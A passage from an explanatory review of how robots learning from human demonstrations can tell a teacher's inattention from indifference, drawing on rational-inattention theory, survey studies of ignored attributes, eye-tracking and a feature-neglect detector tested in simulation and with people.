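| Ben, if his attention rises to 0.1 | 55% | 88% |
| Ana, if five laptops are 10 times as bad | 55% | 88% |
| Ben, if his attention rises to 1 | 55% | about 100% |

A jump to almost 100% is good evidence that the person had been neglecting the laptop. If Ana had been paying full attention throughout, she would have to regard five laptops as 100 times as bad as one to produce the same jump, which is hard to believe. A rise to 88% is more ambiguous, because five laptops could plausibly be ten times as bad if they hold all of somebody's backups. A rise to 73% doesn't show that the person barely cares, because Ben may be so occupied with the cup that he can't spare more attention, whatever is on the table.

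### Testing for a consistent cost of attention

The Ana and Ben example assumes a particular cost of attention, but economists have developed a test that doesn't require knowing the cost. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces the need for it to Block and Marschak, who warned in 1960 that choices alone can't separate "perceptibility" from "desirability". Somebody who picks an orange over an apple may prefer oranges, or may not have noticed the apple. Caplin argues for recording how often a person takes each action in each state of the world, when the observer knows the state and the person has to find it out.

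In the cup task, we could hide the laptop behind a row of boxes, on the left or the right with equal probability. The teacher can lean over and look, carefully or not, before carrying the cup down one side. Suppose avoiding an old laptop is worth 1 unit of reward and avoiding a new one is worth 4. Suppose also that the teacher takes the side without the laptop 60% of the time when the laptop is old and 90% of the time when it is new.

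Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test for whether such mistakes fit a rational trade-off between the cost of information and its benefits. It has two conditions:

- Given what the person's action reveals about what they knew, no other action would have earned more on average. Here, the teacher takes the clear side more than half the time, so switching sides would make things worse.
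- Exchanging levels of attention between tasks would not raise the total reward. The teacher earns 1 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.2 over the two tasks. If they had looked carefully for the old laptop and carelessly for the new one, they would have earned 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.3.

The exchange would leave the total cost of attention unchanged, so a rational person would never choose an arrangement that the exchange could improve. If the teacher had taken the clear side 90% of the time for the old laptop and 60% for the new one, no fixed cost of attention could explain those choices. Conversely, any data that satisfy both conditions fit some cost of attention.

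The choices also bound that cost. Looking carefully instead of carelessly raises the chance of taking the clear side by 0.3. This wasn't worth the extra effort for the old laptop, so the cost is at least 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. It was worth it for the new one, so the cost is at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. More tasks with different stakes would narrow the range.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the teacher was inattentive, though. A common assumption is that attention costs are proportional to the *Shannon information* a person acquires, a measure of how much their uncertainty falls. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) gives a condition for this cost which implies that the log-odds of taking the clear side are proportional to the stakes. A teacher who takes the clear side 60% of the time for the old laptop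 would then do so 83.5% of the time for the new one. Somebody who knows exactly where the laptop is but chooses noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, would produce the same two percentages. If attention has this kind of cost, raising the stakes in this task can't distinguish inattention from noisy choice.

### YouTube comments

Hoiles and colleagues applied the test to about 140,000 YouTube videos, published by 25,000 channels between 2007 and 2015. They treated the viewers of each category of video as a single decision-maker. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action combined the number of comments it had after two days with how far likes outnumbered dislikes. The utilities weren't set in advance, so the program searched for utilities and attention costs that were consistent with each other.

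The paper compared the 18 categories two at a time, and 45 of the 153 pairs passed. These were all the pairs among ten categories, which contain 90% of the videos. The paper reports this as 56% of categories passing. The pairs that failed came close to passing. With the Shannon cost, only two categories passed. The estimated utilities predicted commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy.

This is weak evidence about what viewers value. If the program can choose the utilities freely, a constant utility satisfies both conditions, just as a zero reward explains any behaviour in ordinary IRL. The test is therefore informative only if the program excludes such solutions. Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But a video with more viewers will get more comments even if no viewer cares how popular it is. As with the taxi drivers' routes, accurate predictions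 don't show what people prefer.

### Which assumptions do the separating?

The examples that separate attention from preference all rely on an assumption that we can't infer from behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues fixed the reward and solved for attention. For Ana and Ben, we had to know roughly how much worse five laptops are than one. The boxes example assumed known stakes and an attention cost that stayed the same between tasks.

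If we know only that the new laptop matters four times as much as the old one, avoiding the old one is worth θ and avoiding the new one is worth 4θ, where θ is now a positive value. The penalty for the extra attention then lies between 0.3θ and 1.2θ. A teacher who cares ten times as much about both laptops and finds the extra attention ten times as tiresome behaves exactly the same. Varying the stakes therefore reveals the value of the laptop only relative to the penalty for attention. We still can't separate the two, just as we couldn't separate β_i from θ_i in the product β_i θ_i.

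A known reward can fix the scale if it depends on the same hidden fact. Suppose we pay the teacher whenever the cup passes the laptop. The teacher will use whatever they see to avoid the laptop if the payment is less than θ, and to steer towards it if the payment is more. A teacher who takes the clear side 55% of the time for a payment of $1, and 45% for $2, values avoiding the laptop at between $1 and $2. This follows from the first condition of the test, so it holds as long as the teacher is at all attentive. But it assumes that they think about the money and the coffee equally. Conlon's participants gave unequal attention even to attributes worth the same amount of money, and a teacher who remembers the payment but forgets the risk of a spill will seem to care less about the laptop than they do.

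The other requirement is a stable cost of attention. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) presents a test for IRL that uses at least two environments, where the rewards differ but the person's prior beliefs and attention cost stay the same. He calls this a "crucial assumption". Even if this holds and there are unlimited observations in each environment, the method gives sets of possible utilities and costs instead of single values.

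Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) study a more general version, in which the importance of reward relative to the effort of paying attention can change from task to task. With only two tasks, as in the boxes example, this version does not restrict how accuracy responds to the stakes. If the teacher looks less carefully for the new laptop than for the old one, we can always explain this by saying that looking took more effort the second time.

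That could easily happen with a real teacher, who may be tired by the second task or have a fuller cup to watch. An experimenter can reduce the risk by mixing the two tasks in random order and filling the cup to the same level each time. It is harder to stop the stakes themselves from changing how much effort attention takes. A teacher who is nervous about the new laptop may watch the cup's rim more closely, which leaves less attention for locating the laptop.

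## What have choice experiments found about people who ignore attributes?

Economists call the same problem in surveys *attribute non-attendance*. An *attribute* is a feature, such as the fare of a train journey. In a *choice experiment*, respondents repeatedly choose between a few options that have the same attributes at different levels. For example, Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe (2016), in *Joint use of attribute importance rankings and non-attendance data in choice experiments*, asked consumers in Lebanon to choose between hypothetical shawarma sandwiches that differed in safety certificate, size, price and convenience. Researchers can use such choices to calculate how much extra people would pay for a certificate, but only if those people considered the price.

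The researcher decides how the attributes vary. *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments* (Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues, 2017) described packets of coffee by price and four sustainability labels. With four possible prices and each label present or absent, there are 64 possible packets and 4,096 pairs. The researchers reduced these to eight pairs, in which each label appeared on only one of the two packets, so participants could favour or pass up each label in every choice. The equivalent in the cup task would be putting the laptop within reach in every scene.

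Most of these studies fit the logit formula. The coefficient they estimate for an attribute corresponds to the product β_i θ_i, not to the weight θ_i alone. Dividing this coefficient by the cost coefficient and reversing the sign gives *willingness to pay*, the money a person would give up for one more unit of the attribute. If someone ignores cost, their cost coefficient is zero, so their willingness to pay comes out infinite.

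### Asking people, or inferring it from their choices

Researchers find *stated* non-attendance by asking respondents which attributes they ignored, either after each choice or at the end of the survey. They find *inferred* non-attendance with a *latent-class model*, which treats the respondents as a mixture of groups without knowing who belongs to which. With K attributes there are 2^K groups, one for each combination of attended and ignored attributes. The probability of one person's choices y_1, …, y_T is

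Σ_s π_s Π_t P(y_t | coefficients of group s),

where π_s is the share of people in group s. An ignored attribute has a coefficient of zero. An attended one has the same coefficient b in every group that attends to it. The program estimates b and the shares, and researchers have commonly taken the total share of the groups with a zero as the share of people who ignore the attribute.

In one study that Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) cite in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, 90% of respondents appeared to ignore cost. Hess and colleagues suspected that many such people respond to the attribute, but only weakly. The model allows only two values for the coefficient, 0 and b, so it assigns anyone with a small coefficient to one group or the other.

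Suppose Ana attends fully to the laptop but gives it a weight of only −0.2, and she takes the far route in six ties out of ten. The probability of exactly six is 24% with her true weight, 21% with a weight of zero and 2% with a weight of −2. A model that allows only weights of 0 and −2 will therefore favour zero for her by about ten to one. If half of a large group of teachers are like Ana and the other half have a weight of −2, the best-fitting model of this kind classifies just over 40% of all the teachers as ignoring the laptop, although none of them ignore it.

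### How far the zeros shrink

Hess and colleagues tested their suspicion on three online surveys in which people chose between three options at a time:

- 368 British rail and bus commuters made ten choices each between journeys with six attributes, including fare, crowding and delays.
- 996 British rail commuters made eight choices each between tickets with five attributes.
- 915 respondents to a survey by the Latin American airline LAN made ten choices each between flights.

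The researchers first fitted the model with two values for each attribute, one of them fixed at zero. They then fitted a freer model that estimates both values. If many people really ignored an attribute, the lower value should have come out near zero, but in 13 of 18 cases it was significantly different from zero. The freer model also fitted much better, raising the log-likelihood by between 106 and 137 with five to seven extra parameters.

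In the first survey, for example, 44% of commuters seemed to ignore the fare in the model with fixed zeros. In the freer model, about half had a fare coefficient of −11.7 and the other half had one of −0.85, so the second group still responded to the fare, but about a fourteenth as strongly as the first.

The freer model has the opposite weakness. If only a few people ignore an attribute, it may merge them with people who care a little. Hess and colleagues therefore fitted a third model, which keeps a group at exactly zero but lets everyone else's coefficients vary continuously across people. The table compares the share of people who appear to ignore each attribute in the first and third models. The last column gives the freer model's result.

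| Survey and attribute | Share ignoring it, everyone else alike | Share ignoring it, others vary | Lower value differs from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters: travel time | 53% | 0% | yes |
| Commuters: fare | 44% | 0% | yes |
| Commuters: crowding | 79% | 0% | yes |
| Commuters: frequency of delays | 74% | 0% | yes |
| Commuters: length of delays | 81% | 48% | yes |
| Commuters: delay alerts by text | 76% | 60% | no |
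| Rail: travel time | 42% | 11% | yes |
| Rail: fare | 39% | 16% | yes |
| Rail: reserved seat | 37% | 19% | yes |
| Rail: free wifi | 94% | 80% | no |
| Rail: flexible ticket | 91% | 82% | no |
| Flights: fare | 25% | 9% | yes |
| Flights: frequent-flyer benefits | 64% | 47% | yes |
| Flights: standard seat reservation | 13% | 0% | yes |
| Flights: preferential seat reservation | 44% | 38% | yes |
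| Flights: changes before departure | 43% | 25% | yes |
| Flights: changes after departure | 47% | 30% | no |
| Flights: refund | 81% | 72% | no |

The average over the 18 rows falls from 57% to 30%. The researchers acknowledge that the exact shares in the third model depend on the distribution they chose for the other people's coefficients, a lognormal, which can place many people close to zero. But removing the zero group made the fit significantly worse in all three surveys, so some respondents probably gave some attributes no weight at all. The highest remaining shares are for extras such as wifi and refunds, which many travellers may have no use for.

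With these models, researchers can tell whether a coefficient is zero or only small, but not how much of its size is due to attention and how much to preference. Hess and colleagues interpret a small coefficient as caring a little, as their title suggests. But Ben would also have a small coefficient, even though he cares a lot, because he gives the attribute little attention.

### Asking people why

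Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked respondents why they had ignored attributes. Some said the attribute made no difference to them. Their true weight for it is zero, and the standard treatment in effect leaves them out of the estimate, which can bias it. Others said they had ignored an attribute to make choosing easier, but their choices still responded to it. The study's working paper also describes a third group, whose reasons were closer to protest and whose answers give no information about what they value.

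In *Decision heuristic or preference?*, Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018) studied German tourists choosing between Danish fishing sites. They report that between 13% and 84% of those who ignored attributes did so because the attributes were unimportant to them. Because that range is so wide, we can't assume that people in a new survey ignored an attribute because it was unimportant to them, or that they did so to simplify the choice.

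Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, also compared what people said they had ignored with how they chose. He surveyed 916 British rail travellers, and about two thirds said they had ignored free wifi. At an average fare of £35, this group would still pay £1.00 for it, compared with £5.02 for the others. Those who said they had ignored seat reservations would pay £1.11 for one, compared with £5.67 for the others. Everyone who claimed to ignore an attribute may have given it a little weight, or some may have truly ignored it while the rest valued it more highly. For example, if 80% of the first group ignored wifi and the rest valued it at £5, the average would also be £1.

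So when a teacher says "I wasn't thinking about the laptop", the laptop may still have affected the path they took. People can also compare attributes they say they ignored. In the study by Chalak and colleagues, all the respondents ranked the attributes by importance, including people who had said they ignored several of them. The rankings and statements together predicted choices better than either did alone.

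### Does experience reduce ignoring?

Heidenreich and colleagues looked for a way to find out why people ignore attributes without relying on people's own explanations. If people do it to save effort, those who already know the product should do it less, because choosing is easier for them. If people ignore attributes because they don't value them, experience needn't have that effect, and people may even learn from it that some attributes aren't worth paying for.

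In one survey about a service that helps with underperforming doctors, managers in Britain's National Health Service chose up to eleven times between two support packages and buying neither. The packages differed in advice, mediation and similar help, two kinds of assessment, and cost. Of the 451 managers who replied, 330 had used the service before and 113 had not.

The experienced managers ignored more attributes. Only 5% attended to all five, compared with 17% of the others. They were more likely to ignore advice (37% against 12%) and mediation (52% against 30%), the two services they were most likely to have used. For clinical assessments, which few managers in either group had experienced, the difference was less than one percentage point. In discussion groups before the survey, managers had complained that the service was bureaucratic or said they could handle problems themselves.

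This is reasonable evidence that preferences explain much of the ignoring in this case. The latent-class model was of the kind that Hess and colleagues criticise, so some managers who seemed to ignore advice may have valued it slightly. That would barely weaken the conclusion, since a low value is also a preference. A bigger problem is that experienced managers may choose by routine and therefore consider fewer attributes. Heidenreich and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in other settings, but consider it unlikely here because such problems with doctors are rare.

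The explanation matters for the estimates. Suppose 40% of respondents ignore advice, 20% ignore cost, and the others have coefficients b for advice and −c for cost. If ignoring is only a shortcut, everybody's willingness to pay is b/c. If it reflects a true lack of interest, the paper's formula gives

(0.6 × b) / (0.8 × c) = 0.75 b/c.

Assuming that people ignored attributes as a shortcut, rather than out of preference, gave values for the support packages that were 1.08 to 1.30 times as high. Both sets of values came from the same choices and the same fitted model.

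### Where people look

An eye-tracker can show whether someone looked at an attribute, without relying on their memory or choices. It records *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013), in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, tracked the eyes of 40 people while they chose between shopping baskets on 12 cards. Each basket had a price and a red, amber or green rating for salt, sugar, fat and saturated fat.

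Most people looked at most attributes most of the time. The researchers counted an attribute as ignored on a card if the person fixated on it fewer than twice. By that rule, 35 of the 40 people ignored something on at least one card, but only six ignored an attribute on most cards. People's gaze and their own accounts of what they ignored predicted each other very poorly. One person never looked at the price but named it as one of the two attributes they had considered. Four people spent more time than average looking at sugar but said they had ignored it. Balcombe and colleagues suggest that such answers may arise when a person notices the salt rating, knows that too much salt is bad for them, chooses the salty food anyway and then reports having ignored salt.

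Van Loo and colleagues then tested whether attributes that people didn't look at affected their choices. They tracked 81 coffee buyers over 645 choices. The share of people who ignored a label depended heavily on the definition of attention. Between 41% and 56% of participants ignored any given label in most of their choices if attending to it required two fixations, but only 12% to 23% did if one was enough.

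The researchers tried six definitions of not looking at an attribute and, under each one, estimated a separate coefficient for each of the five attributes when people had not looked at it. Of these 30 coefficients, 17 did not differ significantly from zero, which is weak evidence that they were zero because the study had so few people. The other 13 did, including all six for price, so someone could count as not looking at the price under every definition and still avoid expensive coffee. They may have seen the price from the corner of their eye, or the tracker may have missed a glance. Van Loo and colleagues also compared gaze with non-attendance inferred from each person's choices, and the two measures did not consistently identify the same people.

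Likewise, a teacher who looks only at the rim of the cup may still see the laptop well enough to avoid it. Looking straight at the laptop doesn't show that they care about it either. But if a teacher looks at the laptop several times and then passes close to it on an open table, it is less likely that they simply failed to notice it.

*Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018) combined choice experiments with eye-tracking on 109 and 117 participants, and found that people can overlook whole options as well as attributes. Overlooked options are a separate source of error for IRL, because the Boltzmann formula assumes that the person considered every available path.

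### Which way the estimates go wrong

Ignoring attributes also distorts estimates of how much people's preferences differ. Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2023), in *When Zeros Count*, compared five models in ten applications. They found that some people ignored attributes in all ten, even when the choice was simple or the stakes were high. The direction of the bias depended on where zero lies among the preferences of people who consider the attribute.

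We can see why from the variance. Suppose a share a of people ignore an attribute, and the weights of the others have mean μ and variance σ². If we treat the ignorers' zeros as preferences, the variance across everybody is

(1 − a)σ² + a(1 − a)μ².

Suppose 30% of teachers ignore the laptop, while half of the rest have a weight of −1 and half a weight of −3. The true variance among those who attend to it is 1, but the formula gives 1.54 because the zeros lie outside the range of real preferences. If the feature is instead whether the cup passes to the left or the right of a vase, and the attending teachers' weights are −1 and +1, the true variance is still 1. The formula now gives 0.7 because the zeros fall in the middle of the range. Overlooked features can therefore make people seem either more or less divided than they are.

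Estimates of value can also be wrong in either direction. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, reanalysed two surveys with a simple model in which one group attends to everything and the other chooses at random. In a survey of 906 people about restoring a Florida estuary, 24% fell into the random group, and allowing for them lowered estimated willingness to pay by 15% to 20%. In a survey of 485 charter-boat anglers, 45% fell into the random group, and allowing for them raised the estimated value of being allowed to keep more fish by 14% to 27% for most species but lowered it by 26% for king mackerel. Because this model again allows only zero or one common value for each coefficient, the 24% and 45% may include people who responded weakly to the attributes.

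Hindsley and colleagues also found that, of 70 articles with choice experiments in six leading environmental economics journals from 2021 to 2025, three quarters didn't mention non-attendance. In *Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non‐Attendance in Different Elicitation Formats*, Yangui, Akaichi and Gil (2025) compared hypothetical choices with ones that had real consequences. They found that allowing for non-attendance significantly changed the estimated willingness to pay but did little to improve the model's predictive power.

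### Putting the tax on the price tag

Another approach is to change what people notice without changing their preferences, as in a reminder test. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) did this in a Californian grocery store for *Salience and Taxation*. American shops usually display prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. For three weeks, the researchers put extra tags on several hundred cosmetics and toiletries, showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. The tags did not change what shoppers paid.

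Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8% compared with other products in the store and with the same products in two similar stores. Shoppers who were already taking the tax into account would have had no reason to buy less. The researchers estimated that, without the tags, shoppers responded to the tax only about a third as strongly as to an equal rise in the displayed price. Shoppers were unlikely to have ignored the tax because they didn't know about it, since most of those surveyed knew which products were taxable.

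A dollar of tax and a dollar of price are worth the same, as with Conlon's coins and boxes, so a β_tax about a third of β_price suggests that shoppers took about a third of the tax into account on average. Laptop distance can't be checked this way because no other attribute is known to be worth the same. The average for tax could also arise in two ways: a third of shoppers took the whole tax into account while the rest forgot it, or everyone allowed for a third of it.

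### From surveys to a robot's teacher

Much of this carries over to demonstrations because the formula is the same. A program that gives each feature either no weight or one standard weight will misclassify low-priority features as ignored there too. The main difference is that a survey researcher can make the price differ in every choice, so a coefficient near zero usually reflects something about the respondent. In a demonstration, it may reflect only the setup, such as where the laptop stood.

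Hess and colleagues warn that even in surveys, people may seem to ignore an attribute because its levels were too close together or because too few of the choices gave it a chance to matter. If two fares differ by 10p, somebody who cares about money may reasonably disregard the difference. Their choices then give little evidence of how much they care about the fare, and the model classifies them as ignoring it.

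Survey respondents also have every attribute listed for them, while a teacher has to notice the laptop unprompted, which could make neglect more common in demonstrations. But a spilled coffee has real consequences, which could make neglect less common. Hess and colleagues suspect that people who ignore the cost in a survey do so because they aren't spending real money. The share of survey respondents who ignore an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how often teachers neglect a feature.

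In simulated surveys, *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?* found that researchers could infer non-attendance only if a person ignored the attribute in every choice. When simulated respondents ignored one attribute in only some choices, the estimates for all the other attributes were biased as well. A teacher who remembers the laptop on only some runs could similarly distort the estimated weight on tilt.

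Finally, a latent-class model uses thousands of choices by hundreds of people to estimate what share of a population ignores an attribute. A robot usually has one teacher and perhaps ten demonstrations, but it takes about 780 choices to distinguish Ana from someone who is indifferent.

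## Can a robot detect a neglected feature and ask for demonstrations of it?

Ten demonstrations are too few to measure a small weight, but they may be enough to show which features the teacher wasn't controlling. Merker and colleagues built a system that lets a robot detect such a feature, name it and ask for demonstrations of it. Their work follows earlier research on the related problems that people change some things by accident and care about things the program has no feature for.

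### Accidental changes and missing features

Suppose the robot carries the cup too high, and the person pushes the arm down towards the table, tipping the cup slightly. A program that treats everything about the push as deliberate will conclude that the person wants the cup lower and tilted. To avoid this, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the program learn about one feature at a time, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) summarises.

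Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the details. The program estimates the path the person intended by bending the planned path in the direction of the push. The ordinary update is then

new θ_i = old θ_i + α (φ_i(intended path) − φ_i(planned path)),

where α is a step size. If the push raises closeness to the table by 0.3 and lowers uprightness by 0.1, the table weight rises by 0.3α and the upright weight falls by 0.1α. The one-at-a-time rule updates only the feature that changed most, so the upright weight stays where it was.

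Twelve people tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, the one-at-a-time rule learned weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule led to a path with a better cup angle but a worse height. The rule can also discard a small change that the person intended. It doesn't help with neglect, because somebody who never thinks about the laptop won't push the arm away from it.

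*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect missing features. The program estimates the reward weights together with a number β, which measures how well those weights explain what the person did. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the person probably cares about something that isn't among the program's features.

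In a test of this method, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup past a laptop. The program had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance to the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the program had no feature for, β was low throughout. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting the laptop.

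When a person corrects the robot by pushing it, the program compares the force of the push with the least force that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the push seems to use more force than necessary, the person probably had some other purpose, and the program learns less from it. In a study with 12 people, this method kept the robot closer to the desired path when the correction concerned an unknown feature, and made no significant difference when it concerned a known one. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

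Their method would also miss a neglected feature. Suppose the teacher's products β_i θ_i are 4 for uprightness and 0 for laptop distance. A single β of 4 with weights of 1 and 0 fits the demonstrations perfectly, so the program's confidence is high and it gives laptop distance no weight. Detecting neglect requires a separate β for each feature.

Once a program detects that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the person guide the arm from places where the feature is strongly present to places where it isn't. For the laptop, the person could start directly above the keyboard and move the arm away. These demonstrations teach the program what to measure. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), which uses the same laptop example, treats learning how much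 the features matter as a further step.

### Detecting neglect from variation between runs

Merker and colleagues assume that the list of features is complete and look for the ones the teacher neglected. Their procedure, *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*, has five steps:

1. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task.
2. The program computes the variance of each remaining feature across the initial demonstrations.
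3. It compares these variances with those of simulated teachers and picks the most probable set of neglected features.
4. The robot names those features and asks for more demonstrations.
5. The program fits the weights to all the demonstrations, using different attention coefficients for the old and new ones.

The idea behind step 2 is that a teacher who controls a feature keeps it at similar values from run to run, while a feature nobody controls varies widely. But a variance that is large for height may be small for laptop distance, so the program needs a baseline for comparison.

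Merker and colleagues therefore simulated 16 teachers, one for every combination of the cup task's four features that a teacher could attend to. Each teacher had a coefficient of 80 for the features they attended to and 0 for the others, and gave 20 demonstrations. They repeatedly drew ten of each teacher's 20 demonstrations at random and computed the variance of every feature. For laptop distance, the variances from the eight teachers who attended to it form one *reference distribution*, and those from the eight who ignored it form another. Both are approximately chi-squared.

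Suppose distance from the laptop follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm for attentive teachers and 10 cm for inattentive ones. A standard deviation of 8 cm across a teacher's ten runs is then 11 times as likely if the teacher is inattentive, while one of 6 cm is four times as likely if the teacher is attentive. A standard deviation of about 6.8 cm is equally likely in both cases. If the program used that value as its cut-off, it would wrongly flag about 5% of attentive teachers and miss about 10% of inattentive ones.

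This is much easier than telling Ana from an indifferent person, which took 780 choices, because the program only has to distinguish strong attention from none. But it has no category for anything in between, so it classifies a teacher who attends slightly to a feature as attending either strongly or not at all. Survey models that allow only two values for a coefficient have the same limitation.

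The program scores a possible set of neglected features by multiplying the likelihoods of all the variances by a prior probability for the set. This assumes that the variances are independent once we know which features the teacher attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If the laptop's owner sits right behind it, a teacher who attends only to the owner will also keep a steady distance from the laptop, and the program may infer that the teacher attended to both.

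### What the variance can't show

Neglect and indifference both make the product β_i θ_i zero, so high variance doesn't distinguish them, and the reference distribution for ignored features covers both. Merker and colleagues accept this and treat high variance only as a reason to ask for demonstrations of the feature.

Low variance is a bigger problem, because it stops the robot from asking. In the simulations, a feature the teacher ignores varies more or less at random. But a real teacher watching the rim of the cup may move straight from start to goal on every run, passing the laptop at nearly the same distance. With the reference values above, a standard deviation of 2 cm in that distance favours the hypothesis that the teacher was attending to the laptop by about 300 to 1, even though the teacher never looked at it.

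The same thing can happen with an unexercised feature. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table, its distance might vary by only 1 cm whatever the teacher wants. Whether the reference distributions help depends on where the laptop was when the researchers simulated the teachers:

- If it was in the middle of the table, the program compares the real teacher with people who had a choice. A standard deviation of 1 cm then favours attention by about 450 to 1, and the program classifies the feature as well taught.
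- If it was at the far edge there too, attentive and inattentive teachers have nearly the same variances. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the program isn't misled, but it has no evidence either way and its answer depends on the prior.

The second case suggests a simple addition to the procedure. If the two reference distributions for a feature nearly coincide, the program could report that the layout gives no information about it. Merker and colleagues create every gap in their simulations by setting an attention coefficient to zero, so their experiments don't test whether the program can detect unexercised features.

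Changing the start and goal positions can cause the reverse error, because it adds variation that the teacher didn't choose. The reference distributions correct for this only if the simulated teachers had a similar mix of starts and goals.

Attention to a feature can even increase variance. Suppose 95 of every 100 available paths pass close to the laptop and the other five go wide, one unit farther away. An indifferent teacher goes wide 5% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.048. A teacher whose βθ for laptop distance is 3 goes wide 51% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.25. The variance falls again only when the preference is much stronger and the teacher goes wide nearly every time. The reference teachers, with their coefficient of 80, have a preference that strong, so the program may classify moderate attention as neglect. The averages differ clearly in this example, but the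 detector uses only the variances.

### Deciding which features are relevant

If the robot asked about every feature with a high variance, it would ask about the apple, the bowl, the fork and the marker as well. Merker and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to prevent this. They describe the task in the prompt, including a fragile cup that might slip, and ask about one feature at a time. They instruct the model to mark a feature as relevant only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a "clearly undesirable outcome", and as irrelevant if this is unclear.

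The filter also reduces computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with each feature. Eight features give 256 sets, while four give 16.

For a typical teacher, this is a sensible way to separate indifference from neglect. Most people want to protect a laptop and don't mind how close a cup gets to an apple. But the filter has no information about the particular teacher. If the laptop is broken and about to be recycled, the robot will still ask about it, which wastes a few demonstrations. Dropping a feature the teacher cares about is a worse mistake. If the marker is uncapped and lying on somebody's only copy of a drawing, the teacher may care about it a great deal, but the program drops it before processing the demonstrations, so the robot never asks. The instruction to reject unclear cases makes this mistake more likely.

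### Fitting the old and new demonstrations together

After the request, the program has two sets of demonstrations from a teacher whose attention changed between them. Merker and colleagues assume the same true weights θ for both sets but use different attention coefficients. For a neglected laptop, β_laptop is low in the old set and high in the new one, while the coefficients for the other features go from high to low. The program then finds the weights that maximise the combined likelihood of both sets.

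For example, suppose the teacher chooses between two routes that differ by one unit of proximity to the laptop. The teacher takes each route five times in the ten old runs, then takes the far route in four of the five new ones. An ordinary fit pools all 15 runs. The teacher took the far route in nine of them, so the estimated weight is −ln(9/6), or about −0.4. If the program sets β_laptop to 0 for the old runs and 1 for the new ones, only the new runs affect the estimate, which becomes −ln 4, or about −1.4. If the teacher was inattentive at first, −1.4 is the better estimate.

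But if the teacher was indifferent all along, the old runs were good evidence, and the program has thrown them away. An indifferent teacher has a 19% chance of taking the far route in at least four out of five runs. The new demonstrations can in principle distinguish indifference from neglect, but there are too few of them to do so reliably.

The new runs also contribute little to the weight on tilt, because the program assumes that the teacher has stopped attending to it. The program therefore gets the trade-off between laptop distance and tilt by comparing the new runs with the old ones. That trade-off is correct only if the teacher attended to the laptop in the new runs as closely as to tilt in the old ones.

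### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues first tested the procedure with simulated teachers and a simulated seven-joint arm. They generated 50,000 trajectories from 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions. Each teacher gave 10 initial demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four task features, then up to five more when asked. The researchers scored the learned weights by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories ranked highest by those weights, relative to the range of true rewards in the test set. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

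The experiments compared the procedure with one that chose a random feature for each request, one that chose a random feature once and used it for every request, and an ideal version that was always given the features the teacher had ignored. With one ignored feature, the procedure beat both random methods in all four cases and came close to the ideal version. With two, it had an advantage for all six pairs, though its size depended on the pair.

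Unlike with the other features, when the teacher ignored the table feature, which measures the cup's height, the learned reward was already high before the robot requested demonstrations. Paths that did well on the other three features happened to do well on height too, so more demonstrations could add little. A feature can therefore be neglected without much harm, at least if the robot works in similar scenes. In their follow-up, Merker and colleagues also report that the detector sometimes flags well-demonstrated features as neglected, and that these errors carry over into later steps.

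A second set of experiments added the apple, bowl, fork and marker as distractors, to which the simulated teachers gave no weight. With the language model's filter, the procedure again learned faster than the random methods. Part of this advantage comes from the filter alone. If one of four features is ignored, a method that picks a feature at random for each of five requests has a 76% chance of asking about the ignored one at least once. With eight features, the chance falls to 49%. Comparing the procedure with a random choice among the four features that passed the filter would have been a stricter test of the variance detector.

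The simulations show that the procedure works if its assumptions hold. A simulated teacher who gets a request about the laptop attends to it fully and ignores everything else, much as the fitting step assumes. Merker and colleagues call this a conservative model, since a real person would probably still pay some attention to the other features and so give more informative demonstrations. But a real person may also misunderstand the request. The simulated teachers also always cared about all four task features, so a request was warranted whenever the detector found one they had ignored.

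### Results with people

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. Each participant taught it under three conditions:

- *Unguided*: the robot simply asked for a demonstration.
- *Rollout*: the robot first carried the mug according to the reward it had learned so far, so the participant could look for mistakes.
- *Explanation*: the robot asked the participant to focus on a feature about which it was uncertain.

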